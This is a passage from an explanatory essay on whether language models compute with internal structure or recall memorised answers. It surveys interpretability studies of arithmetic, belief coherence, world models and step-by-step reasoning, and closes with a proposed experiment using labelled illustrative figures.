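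Other probes have worked on material very different from their training data. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines some probes that Marks and Tegmark trained in 2023 on statements comparing the sizes of numbers. These probes scored 0.97 at separating true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary. A classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49, so wording cannot explain the probes' result.

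Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found both general signals of truth and signals limited to particular subjects. Their probes transferred between most kinds of truth, including logical and ethical ones, but failed on lies told to please a user. These results fit Haller's if a general signal exists but becomes harder to read in strange text. A signal of truth is only one variable, so it could mark "36 + 59 = 95" as true without tracking the carry.

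### Sixteen questions about the same case

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured agreement on a larger scale. They put 16 questions about each case to nine models and tested whether one hidden number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age and blood pressure history
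- whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, given a transcript
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

Three of the questions asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. For the patients, one decision question simply asked whether to screen for kidney disease. Four set a threshold, such as screening anyone with at least a 10% chance of having it. Four offered a bet, and four said how much worse it was to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one. The thresholds, bets and comparisons of harm used equivalent numbers. For example, a bet that wins nine points if the patient is ill and loses one if not is worth taking when the chance of illness is above 10%. Screening is worthwhile above the same 10% chance if missing a case is nine times as bad as screening unnecessarily.

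Write z for the degree of belief. For each decision, Smolin and Wilder fitted

logit P(action) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. Each case has its own z, and each question has its own a and b. The ratio −a/b fixes the belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and b, which must be positive, controls how sharply its choices change around that point.

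Suppose z is 0.2 for one patient, and the prompt says to screen at 10%. If b is 2 and the model follows the instruction, a must be 4.394, because that makes the two choices equally likely at z = 0.1. Then

logit P(screen) = 4.394 + 2 × (−1.386) ≈ 1.62

which is a probability of about 84%. A threshold of one in three would lower a to 1.386 and the probability to 20%. If framing makes no difference, the matching bets should give the same two figures. So once z is known, the formula predicts every decision about that patient.

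Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. They estimated z from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then did the reverse. Their main score, concordance, is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, so guessing would score about 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not improve the predictions.

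#### New framings and new domains

A formula fitted separately to each question might only capture habits specific to that question. Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted a version with the same a and b for all three framings, in which t is the threshold that the prompt implies:

logit P(action) = a + b × (logit(z) − logit(t))

They fitted it on two framings and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then tested it on a new framing and a new domain together. The predictions ranked the most capable models' decisions almost perfectly in all three tests, but were much less accurate than before for weaker models.

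Weaker models' decisions still tended to follow z, but the same belief could lead to different choices in different framings. These models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to take the same action under an equivalent threshold. Caution about betting can be reasonable, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

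### What else could produce the agreement

All 16 questions about a patient contain the same medical details, so agreement among the answers does not establish that they come from a shared state. Two doctors who have never met will rank patients in a similar order because both consider diabetes and age. Separate patterns inside a model could produce answers that agree for the same reason, and one number would then predict all the answers even though no single state produced them. Smolin and Wilder make no claim about what happens inside the network.

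Agreement between answers would be more convincing if the answers also shared their random variation. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and gave a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. In a related test, answers generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning.

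So written reasoning is part of why a model's answers agree. All 16 prompts in the main experiment asked for reasoning first, so a model could write down an estimate and then compare it with the threshold. That estimate would be a shared variable, but it would be in the text, and a new run might produce a different one.

Other studies suggest that reasoning matters more than size. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) measured the coherence of the preferences that GPT-5.4 models expressed:

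| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the middle-sized one was the most coherent in both conditions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between size and the stability of beliefs in 12 models. These results do not conflict with Smolin and Wilder's, who ranked models by capability rather than size.

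Even a real shared state could be shallow. A model that had memorised only that older people with diabetes often have bad kidneys could score each patient on that basis and use the score for every decision. Its answers would agree closely, although it would represent almost nothing about the disease.

That model would still need to turn the score into decisions, and the evidence for structure is better here. The correct choice depends on the numbers in the bet or the costs, and the strongest model's decisions changed at close to the right thresholds. Memorised verdicts on each patient could not explain this, but a narrow procedure could, because the experiment used only four thresholds and each equals one payoff divided by the sum of the two.

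Agreement is also different from accuracy. The concordance score does not depend on whether the patient was ill, so a model that consistently mistook healthy patients for sick ones could score just as well. A model can also look consistent by rarely committing to an answer. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) asked four small models whether a conclusion followed from some premises and whether its opposite did. They counted a contradiction when the probabilities of answering yes to the two questions added to more than 1. Qwen2.5 3B hardly contradicted itself, but it committed to an answer on only 7.4% of the 204 problems. TinyLlama committed to an answer on 79.4% and contradicted itself on every problem. Smolin and Wilder's test is harder to pass by hedging, because a model that gave every patient the same answer would leave no differences to predict.

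Disagreement does not prove that a model has no beliefs, either. Smolin and Wilder note that people also change their choices with the framing and state probabilities that break the rules of probability. Someone can believe an event is 60% likely and still turn down a good bet on it. Asking doctors the 16 questions about kidney disease would show how much agreement to expect from people who understand the illness.

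## What has been found inside models

A model's consistent answers may all come from one internal state or from separate patterns that happen to match. To tell which, researchers have to look inside the network. They have done this most thoroughly with small networks, because they choose the training data and know what the network could have memorised. Large language models are harder to study, and the findings about them are less complete.

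### From memorised sums to rotations

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers, with totals that wrap round at 113. For example, 36 + 59 is still 95, but 80 + 59 is 26, because 139 − 113 = 26. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

A model trained on sums soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call a late jump like this "grokking".

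Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network added. It turns each number into an angle, so that addition becomes rotation. For a whole number k, let

w = 2πk / 113

and let the number a correspond to the angle w × a. Counting up to 113 makes exactly k full turns and ends where it began, so the angles wrap round at 113 just as the numbers do. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

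cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(w(a + b − c))

where the sum runs over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A cosine cannot exceed 1, and all five reach 1 together only at the correct answer. A single value of k would leave too small a margin, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998. With five, a wrong answer that scores well on one wave tends to score badly on others.

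The researchers confirmed that the network relies on this method by removing parts of its computation. When they kept only these five frequencies in its output, its error fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five made the error much larger. When they removed the sines and cosines of all five just before the output stage, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

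The researchers also tracked how the method formed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built the rotation method, while its scores on both old and new sums hardly changed. Then weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. The penalty favoured rotation because memorising needs larger weights.

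For about 8,000 passes, the network's scores gave no sign of the change. Its answers to the training sums were right throughout, although it had switched from recalling them to calculating them. With enough training data there was no delay, and the network learned the training sums and new ones together. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, it never switched to calculating.

Networks can also calculate the same thing in different ways. *Clustering and Alignment*, a 2024 study of modular addition, describes two procedures that transformers learn. The "Clock" resembles reading a clock face, and the "Pizza" is less familiar. The study also cites work on longer sums in which transformers handled the digits in parallel, using different algorithms for different positions.

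A model can keep memorised answers after it learns a general method. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined models that had memorised wrong answers in their training data but still solved the other problems correctly. The components they used to generalise appeared to be a subset of the ones they used to memorise, so memorisation seems to have been built on top of the general method. If a model had wrongly memorised that 36 + 59 is 96, it might still do much of the real addition before giving the stored answer. A wrong answer recalled from memory is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a general method.

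### How many tasks it takes to learn a rule

Modular addition is a single task, but a language model must handle many, including some that first appear in a prompt. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines how many tasks a network must train on before it learns a rule that covers new ones.

Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each pairing eight input numbers with their weighted sum plus some noise, and the network had to predict the next output. Because the researchers fixed the number of tasks in training, they could calculate exactly what a perfect memoriser and a perfect general method would each predict.

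With one weight instead of eight, the two estimates of that weight are

memoriser = Σ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

general method = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Here wᵢ is the weight in the i-th training task, Eᵢ is the total squared error that this weight makes on the examples, and σ² is the amount of noise (0.25). The memoriser averages the tasks it has stored, giving the most influence to those that fit the examples best. The general method, ridge regression, calculates the weight directly from the examples.

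Suppose the stored weights are 1 and 3, and a prompt contains two examples in which an input of 1 gives 5 and an input of 2 gives 10. The true weight is 5, so the correct output for an input of 3 is 15. The memoriser picks 3, the closest stored weight, and predicts 9. The general method estimates a weight of 4.76, slightly too low because it allows for noise, and predicts 14.3.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memoriser. More training on the same tasks pushed networks towards memorising when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, and towards the general rule when there were 32,768 or more. This may explain why the networks that Xie and colleagues trained on only five concepts failed on a concept they had not seen.

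Above the turning point, the networks did slightly worse on their own training tasks than a perfect memoriser would have done. In other words, they learned a rule that training did not strictly reward. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to explain why. They treat a network's predictions as a mixture of the memoriser's and the general method's, with odds that depend on accuracy and simplicity:

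log(odds of memorising) = γ N^(1 − α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memoriser predicts the training data, and ΔK is how much more complex the memoriser is, adjusted for how strongly the network favours simple solutions. The constants γ and α are fitted to the network's behaviour. Early in training N is small, so complexity matters more than accuracy and the network generalises. Later the memoriser's better accuracy can outweigh its complexity.

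Setting the log odds to zero gives the point where memorising takes over:

N = (ΔK / (γΔL))^(1 / (1 − α))

If α is 0.5, for instance, doubling the ratio of ΔK to ΔL makes the general rule last four times as long. More tasks make the memoriser more complex, which delays the change. The formula has only three fitted constants, and it predicted the networks' outputs very accurately across three kinds of task.

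Raventós and colleagues claimed that, with enough tasks, further training only brings a network closer to the general rule. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even then the network slowly drifts towards memorising. The disagreement may matter little in practice, because Wurgaft and colleagues' formula implies that the drift could take almost forever once memorising and the general rule give nearly the same predictions.

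More recent work supports parts of both positions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found two thresholds. The first depends on whether memorisation or the general method forms sooner, since extra tasks slow down memorising but hardly affect how long the general method takes to form. The second probably arises because a network can represent and reliably retrieve only a limited number of separate tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) studied a simplified model of documents about different topics. When there were enough topics, the general solution came first and eventually gave way to a specialised one. The more topics there were, the longer the general solution lasted.

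This is the reverse of modular addition, where memorising came first. The difference is probably due to how well each method fits the training data. Both methods of modular addition fit the training sums perfectly, so the penalty on large weights determines which one the model ends up using. In the regression experiments, the memoriser fits the training tasks better, so long training favours it.

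Larger networks were not more likely to learn rules in these experiments either. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, and Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks needed more tasks before they generalised. But a large language model also trains on far more varied material than a small one could learn from, and these results do not show whether the effect of size or of variety is stronger.

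### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also learn something that is neither a list of answers nor a correct rule. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes how Keyon Vafa of Harvard and colleagues trained transformers to give turn-by-turn directions in New York. The directions were almost always right. The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by the networks' outputs and found hundreds of streets that don't exist, including flyovers and roads with impossible orientations.

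The researchers had designed two tests for a coherent map, and none of the navigation networks did well on them. In the first, two different routes lead to the same corner, so the network should allow the same onward turns after both. In the second, the routes lead to different corners, so the onward routes it allows should differ.

The faults appeared in ordinary use once the researchers added detours. Closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. So few closures can have such a large effect because a long route has many chances to meet one. A route of 40 streets would avoid every closure only about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), so a network that failed at each closure and nowhere else would score about the same. The drop therefore need not mean that a third of the map was wrong, but it does suggest that the network could not recover after leaving its usual routes.

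### Board positions in Othello and noughts and crosses

Networks trained on the board game Othello give a more encouraging result. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of moves, without a board or the rules, which learned to predict legal moves. Probes could read the state of each square from its internal activity, and when the researchers changed that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. That satisfies the intervention test for internal structure. The network also had to work out the position, because a list of moves does not record which pieces have been flipped.

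Vafa's team also tested Othello networks. Nearly all of their moves were legal, but only one network had a coherent model of the game. Networks trained on random choices generally formed better models than those trained on good strategy. Vafa's team attributes this to random players making bad moves that champions would avoid, so the training data covers more of what the rules allow. Something similar may have happened in New York, where sensible routes leave much of the map unexplored.

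The Othello findings are compatible because they come from different tests. A probe can show that a network tracks the position in most games, but the same network could still treat some identical positions differently, which Vafa's tests are designed to detect.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, add that OthelloGPT does not generalise what it has learned to mirrored or rotated boards. They used reinforcement learning to teach small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 language models noughts and crosses, then looked for the same weakness. Training worked well by ordinary measures. With the same answer format, the original models chose the best move 0.4% to 8.0% of the time, and the trained ones 27% to 76%.

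However, the best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in sentences. On boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, the models chose matching moves only about 57% of the time. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that a model missed the symmetry, because a position often has several equally good moves and a player who understands symmetry could choose a different one.

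Nagar and Tan also examined the models' internal activity during training. In a middle layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B, they scored how cleanly boards with different labels separated along the main axis of variation.

| Label | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation | 82 | 194 |
| Symmetry group | 26 | 12 |

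After training, the model organised boards mainly by how far the game had progressed, which anyone can count from the prompt, and much less by threats and winning opportunities. Nagar and Tan conclude that it learned to use visible information better but not to reason about strategy. But the scores measure only what dominates the model's internal activity. The researchers say that training neither added nor removed information about these concepts, so the model may still use strategic information that is less prominent.

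Their test with impossible boards shows that a model can contain information it doesn't use. A probe perfectly distinguished legal boards from ones that could never occur in a real game, but the model still responded to the impossible boards with ordinary moves.

### How large models add

Researchers usually have to start from a finished large language model and trace how it produces one kind of answer. In the open models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, a small proportion of neurons held the rules of thumb for arithmetic. Each of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a number or a result within a certain range.

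For 36 + 59, one neuron might boost results from 90 to 99 and another might boost results ending in 5. Only 95 satisfies both rules. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". In a model whose training they could follow, these heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early in training. They saw no sign of a late switch to a tidy algorithm like the one in Nanda's network.

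In 2025, Anthropic traced a similar but better organised method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model combines a rough estimate of the total with a stored entry for the last digit, and each comes from a separate path through the network. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate puts the total in the range from 88 to 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95.

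This method doesn't obviously need a carry, because the rough estimate already rules out 85, the answer without the carry. A researcher who looked only for a carry might conclude that Claude had no internal structure for addition, when it was using two other variables that determine the answer just as well. The last-digit path resembles what Nanda's network does, since finding the last digit of a sum is addition that wraps round at 10.

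Parts of the mechanism also work in very different texts. Anthropic's researchers found that the stored entry for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when Claude predicted the year of a journal volume from the volume number. That text contained no sum, so a template for questions like "36 + 59 =" would not apply.

The two studies agree more than their names for the mechanism suggest. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries and is correct for numbers of any length, so "heuristic" is too weak a word for it. The estimate of size is more likely to be a narrow procedure, because it has to be accurate to within a few units and models are trained on many more small totals than large ones. Long sums would then be harder, and a model would be more likely to change method as the numbers get longer. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* found that Gemma 2 2B used substantially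 different internal computations for four-digit and eight-digit addition.

These findings all concern answers that a model gives without writing out intermediate steps. A reasoning model can write out a long sum column by column, and it then needs a different procedure for each step.

### Does one direction separate reasoning from recall?

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claim to have found something in four open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) that controls whether the model recalls or calculates.

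They collected questions that need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and questions that need recall, such as the capital of the United States. At each layer they computed

r = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on recall questions

This vector points from recall towards reasoning. In every model, activity on the two kinds of question separated clearly along it, and the same direction separated them in English and Chinese and across subjects from physics to history. Programming tasks, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary. Across a large set of exam questions, a question's position along the direction also correlated closely with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning it needed (0.84 in Llama 3 8B).

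Hong and colleagues then pushed the models' activity along r while the models answered questions. Pushing towards reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro exam's reasoning questions from 29.2% to 44.7%, but raised Mistral 7B's only from 20.8% to 21.7%. The four models gained between 0.8 and 4.1 points on GSM8K's school maths problems. Pushing the other way usually improved recall.

Pushing models away from reasoning lowered their accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, than on GSM8K itself. A slight push even improved accuracy on GSM8K a little, as one would expect if the models partly remembered its answers. The larger drop on GSM-Symbolic fits the same explanation.

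Another result is weaker than it looks. The researchers took 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and for which its activity lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Moving the activity to the other side raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But the questions were chosen because Llama got them wrong, so accuracy could only go up, and almost any disturbance might correct a few. Moving the activity the same distance in a random direction would show how much of the improvement came from r.

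The main challenge comes from Nabi, whose probe separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, but a classifier that used only their vocabulary did almost as well. Nabi also compared the base model with a version trained with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The questions were still perfectly separable in the trained version, but along a different direction. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, an angle of about 63 degrees, and in some middle layers the directions were closer to a right angle.

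So a direction found before training is not a fixed part of the model, though each version of the model might still have a direction that works. Nabi studied one small model with 400 questions and did not repeat the interventions. Hong's result across languages is also hard to explain by vocabulary alone.

A more serious problem is that Hong and colleagues labelled questions rather than methods of answering. Their labels would count 36 + 59 as reasoning whether the model added the numbers or remembered the total. The direction might therefore represent that the question is a maths problem, and pushing along it might help by making the task clearer, as a function vector does. The GSM-Symbolic result is the best evidence against this interpretation, because both sets contain the same kind of problem. Even so, a single switch between reasoning and recall would poorly describe Claude's addition,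 which uses an estimate and a stored table in the same answer.

### Chaining short steps

A model could add numbers column by column largely from memory. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible steps. A model that had memorised all 200 and wrote down each carry could add two fifty-digit numbers that nobody had added before.

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) turns this idea into a general theory, with pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning at opposite ends of a spectrum. Where a model falls between them depends on how much earlier text it needs to choose its next token. If it needs only a little, it can learn short steps and chain them into solutions it never saw, but if it needs most of the text, it has to recognise whole patterns.

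#### Why a few examples can cover many solutions

Suppose the next token depends only on the last c tokens. The possible sequences then form a de Bruijn graph, in which each run of c tokens is a point and each permitted next token is an arrow to another point. A complete solution is a path along the arrows. A model that has learned every arrow on a path can produce that solution even if the whole path never appeared in training.

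There are usually far fewer arrows than paths. Imagine a problem with ten stages and ten options at each, where any option can follow any other. It has 10¹⁰ possible solutions but only 9 × 10 × 10 = 900 arrows. Nadgir and colleagues proved that

average number of examples needed ≤ number of arrows / ε

where the examples are random complete solutions, and ε is the share of paths that may still contain an unseen arrow. To cover 95% of the ten billion solutions, the theorem guarantees that 18,000 examples are enough on average. In this simple case about 500 would do. The researchers also proved that, on some maps, short solutions contain every arrow needed for much longer ones.

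Small transformers trained on artificial maps behaved much as the theory predicts. They needed about seven examples per arrow, and some learned over 95% of the paths after training on as few as one in a hundred billion of them. A path counted as learned if the network gave it at least a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely, which is a generous standard. Networks trained on short paths could also produce longer ones.

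Another experiment suggests a limit. The researchers disguised the map by swapping tokens according to a code that changed along the path. The underlying rules were the same, and a network that learned the code would have needed no more examples than before. But the number of examples needed grew with the number of arrows in the disguised version. The networks had learned the visible steps and missed the simpler structure underneath, much like the navigation networks in New York.

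#### Writing down where the problem stands

Solving most real problems takes more information than the last few words contain, but a model can make those words sufficient by regularly writing down everything it needs to continue. Nadgir and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5 1.5B to solve equations. Some versions wrote only the operations, such as "add 5 to both sides", while others also wrote the resulting equation after each operation.

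The version that wrote every equation got 97.3% right, while the one that wrote only operations got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of a version that gave its answer without any working. So writing more text does not always add useful computation. This model's written steps helped only if they recorded the current state of the problem.

The researchers then replaced an equation in the working with one from a different problem. The version that wrote down every equation usually went on to solve the new one. The swap changed a state that determines the answer, but that state is in the text, not inside the network. When the version that wrote only operations answered correctly, its working was wrong 16.6% of the time, so the working was a poor guide to how the model had reached its answers.

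When the model relies on the last equation it wrote, any mistake carries forward. When the researchers replaced 30% of the model's steps with random but valid operations, the version that wrote every equation solved 190 of 1,000 problems, compared with 428 for the version that wrote only operations. The equation-writing version also began to fail on problems that needed more than 12 steps, the longest in its training data. The equation test therefore supports the claim that short steps can be chained without limit less strongly than the artificial maps do.

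#### Hiding most of the working

Nadgir and colleagues tested whether ordinary reasoning models work in short steps by restricting how much of their own reasoning Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B could use. When generating each token, the models could attend only to the question and a window of recent tokens.

With a window about a tenth as long as the average solution, both models kept roughly 90% of their usual accuracy on GSM8K and 80% on a harder set of maths problems. On the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, the larger model kept 80% and the smaller one 65%. The smaller model reached three-quarters of its usual accuracy on GSM8K with a window of 70 tokens, although its correct solutions were around a thousand tokens long. It got nothing right when it saw 70 earlier tokens chosen at random instead, so its accuracy depended on seeing the recent text.

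The window may hide less than it seems to, because each recent token's internal state can already contain information from earlier tokens, and a network with many layers could pass this information from one window to the next. The question also stayed visible, so the model could always start part of the problem again. A stricter test would erase the internal states as well and let the model continue only from the words in the window.

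Chaining steps helps explain how a model could produce something as long as the 2026 proofs of open problems without having seen anything like the whole argument, but it doesn't show how the model performs each step. A model that reads "carry the 1" and adds it to the next column needs only a short window of text, whether it calculates the new digit or looks it up among 200 memorised entries.

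## An experiment that could separate the accounts

A model that adds by chaining 200 memorised column steps gives the same answers to ordinary sums as a model with a general structure for carrying. Their answers should differ if a prompt changes the carrying rule, because the memorised steps contain the old rule. New numbers are better for detecting stored answers, and unfamiliar wording is better for detecting templates, so a useful experiment has to change the same problems in several ways.

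### What each account predicts

The table compares four accounts of how a model might do sums of a kind it has practised. The last column gives each account's prediction for what happens when an experimenter changes the model's internal activity as if a column of digits had produced a carry. An asterisk marks a prediction shared with another account in the same column of the table.

| Account | Rewording | Altered rule | Rare answers | Related questions | Changing the carry |
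|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Some wordings fail* | Old answer* | Large loss | Separate mistakes* | No exact effect* |
| Stored templates | Some wordings fail* | Old answer* | Small loss* | Separate mistakes* | No exact effect* |
| Learned steps | Little change* | New answer only with written working | Small loss* | Shared mistakes if the answers share their working | Exact effect under the practised rule |
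| One general structure | Little change* | New answer with or without working | Small loss* | Shared mistakes, even in separate runs | Exact effect under both rules |

Stored answers and stored templates share four of the five predictions, but testing with new numbers separates them easily, because a model that has only stored answers has none for a sum it never saw. Learned steps and a general structure both predict that rewording will change little, so a test of prompt sensitivity can't tell these two accounts apart. Testing with rare answers can't either, because even a model that has worked out the right answer may write a more common one, as Llama 3 did with "infield".

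The last row assumes that the structure tracks the size of the carry as a variable. This is a strong assumption, since a person can add correctly without ever having considered a carry of 2.

### Adding with a carry of 2 or 3

An invented kind of addition would let researchers control what a model has practised. Suppose a column that reaches ten carries 2 or 3 to the next column instead of 1. For 126 + 347, the units add up to 13, so the last digit is 3 under any of these rules. The tens add up to 6 plus the carry, so the answer is 473 with the ordinary carry of 1, 483 with a carry of 2, and 493 with a carry of 3. Researchers can therefore often tell from a wrong answer which rule produced it.

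The invented rules would also detect the method Anthropic found in Claude, which combines a rough estimate with a stored last digit. A model that used this method unchanged would answer 473 under all three rules.

The researchers make two copies of an open reasoning model. They train one copy on 50,000 three-digit sums with a carry of 2, and the other on 50,000 with a carry of 3, half of them with written working. Each copy has a familiar rule, which it practised, and an altered rule, which only the other copy practised. If a carry of 3 is harder, averaging the two copies' results cancels the difference. The researchers also pick half of the possible answers at random and make them 30 times as common in training as the rest.

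The researchers choose 1,000 test sums whose answers are common under both rules and 1,000 whose answers are rare under both. Each sum has exactly one carry, from the units to the tens, and neither copy has seen any of them. Every prompt states the rule in one of five wordings: an equation, a plain sentence, a column layout, a shopkeeper's accounts, or instructions to a clerk. The training sums use only two of these. The researchers write all five before seeing any results.

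Five wordings, two rules, two kinds of answer, and reasoning on or off make 40 conditions. With 1,000 sums in each, that is 40,000 prompts for each copy. The researchers add four checks:

- Separate prompts ask what to write and what to carry when a column makes 13. As with the counting questions in the base-9 study, this tests whether the model understood the rule.
- Sums with no carry have the same answer under every rule. If accuracy falls on these too, the new instruction is causing some general disruption.
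- Some prompts ask only whether the answer is above a given number. If the model gives 483 for 126 + 347 when the carry is 3, a shared internal total would also make it deny that the answer is above 490.
- Adults practise one rule and then switch to the other, with and without paper. The riddle study left out people who already knew the riddles, whereas these people would have a habit to resist.

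#### Patching the carry

The researchers then use activation patching with reasoning switched off. The sum 126 + 341 has no carry, so its answer is 467 under either rule. They run the model on a sum that has a carry, such as 215 + 138, copy the activity that seems to represent the carry, and insert it into the run on 126 + 341.

For the copy trained on a carry of 2, the practised rule should now give 487. Under the altered rule, an answer of 497 would mean that the model tracks the carry and takes its size from the prompt, while 487 would mean that it tracks the carry but still gives it the practised size. Any other answer would mean that the researchers had not found a state that works as a carry, though one might exist elsewhere in the network.

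Activity taken from a different wording should work equally well. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison when they patched the heads that name a task. Random activity of the same strength serves as a control.

### Reading the results

The figures below are made up, to illustrate how the study would work. They are averages over the five wordings and both copies.

| Made-up accuracy | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
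|---|---|---|
| Familiar rule, common answers | 94% | 99% |
| Familiar rule, rare answers | 90% | 98% |
| Altered rule, common answers | 41% | 95% |
| Altered rule, rare answers | 38% | 94% |

Suppose also that the model's scores differ by no more than 1.5 points across the wordings, that it passes the comprehension check 97% of the time, and that four-fifths of its wrong answers under the altered rule would be correct under the familiar rule.

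These results would rule out stored answers as the main explanation, because all the test sums were new. They would also be strong evidence against templates, which should fail in at least some of the three new wordings and would need a separate way to do the addition.

With reasoning off, accuracy falls from about 92% under the familiar rule to about 40% under the altered one. The comprehension check suggests that misunderstanding the rule could explain only about 3 percentage points of this drop. Learned steps explain the rest well. The model runs the practised steps with the old carry when it answers at once, but it can replace the carry step and keep the others when it writes out its working.

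If the model used a general structure, we would expect a much smaller fall. But if people working without paper also dropped to 40% and made the same mistakes, the fall would be weak evidence that the model lacked such a structure, because it might only reflect how hard it is to override a habit quickly.

Suppose instead that accuracy under the altered rule stayed near 90% with reasoning off, and that patching gave 497. This would count against the learned-steps account, because the model had not practised the new carry and could not write down intermediate results. Even if it had recombined its learned steps internally, it would be tracking the carry and applying a rule from the prompt to it, which is most of what the general account claims.

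### How many questions the study needs

The difference between the rules is so large in this example that 100 sums would be enough to detect it. Small effects of wording need many more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent questions:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.9 points either way. If the researchers treated the results for two wordings as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference would be 1.34 points, and only a difference of more than about 2.6 points would be statistically significant.

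Comparing the two wordings sum by sum is more precise. If d is the share of the n sums that the model gets right in only one wording, the standard error of a small difference in accuracy is about √(d / n). With 1,000 sums and d at 4%, the standard error is 0.63 points, so a difference of about 1.2 points would be significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point effect, the researchers would need about 3,100 sums with this method and about 14,100 for each wording without it.

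Matching helps only if the model tends to get the same sums right in both wordings. If its successes were independent, d would be 18% and matching would not help. Much of the disagreement may come from random token sampling, which Wang found usually adds more noise to matched comparisons of models than the choice of questions does. Miller calculates that if the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, running each prompt twice reduces the variance of a single score by a third, and running it four times reduces it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

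Miller advises against making the model always choose its most probable token, though this seems like an easier solution. A model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly would then always get it right, and one with a 40% chance would always get it wrong. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

Asking 1,000 sums in five wordings each does not give 5,000 independent answers. If the model got each sum right in every wording or in none, the true standard error would still be 0.95 points, but the simple formula, which treats all the answers as independent, would give 0.42. Miller found this kind of error on maths problems translated into several languages, where the correct standard error was 1.62 points and the simple formula gave 0.86. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids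 the error by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Block's machine

A table could in principle contain the answers to all the researchers' questions, however many they ask. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used this possibility to argue against the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person.

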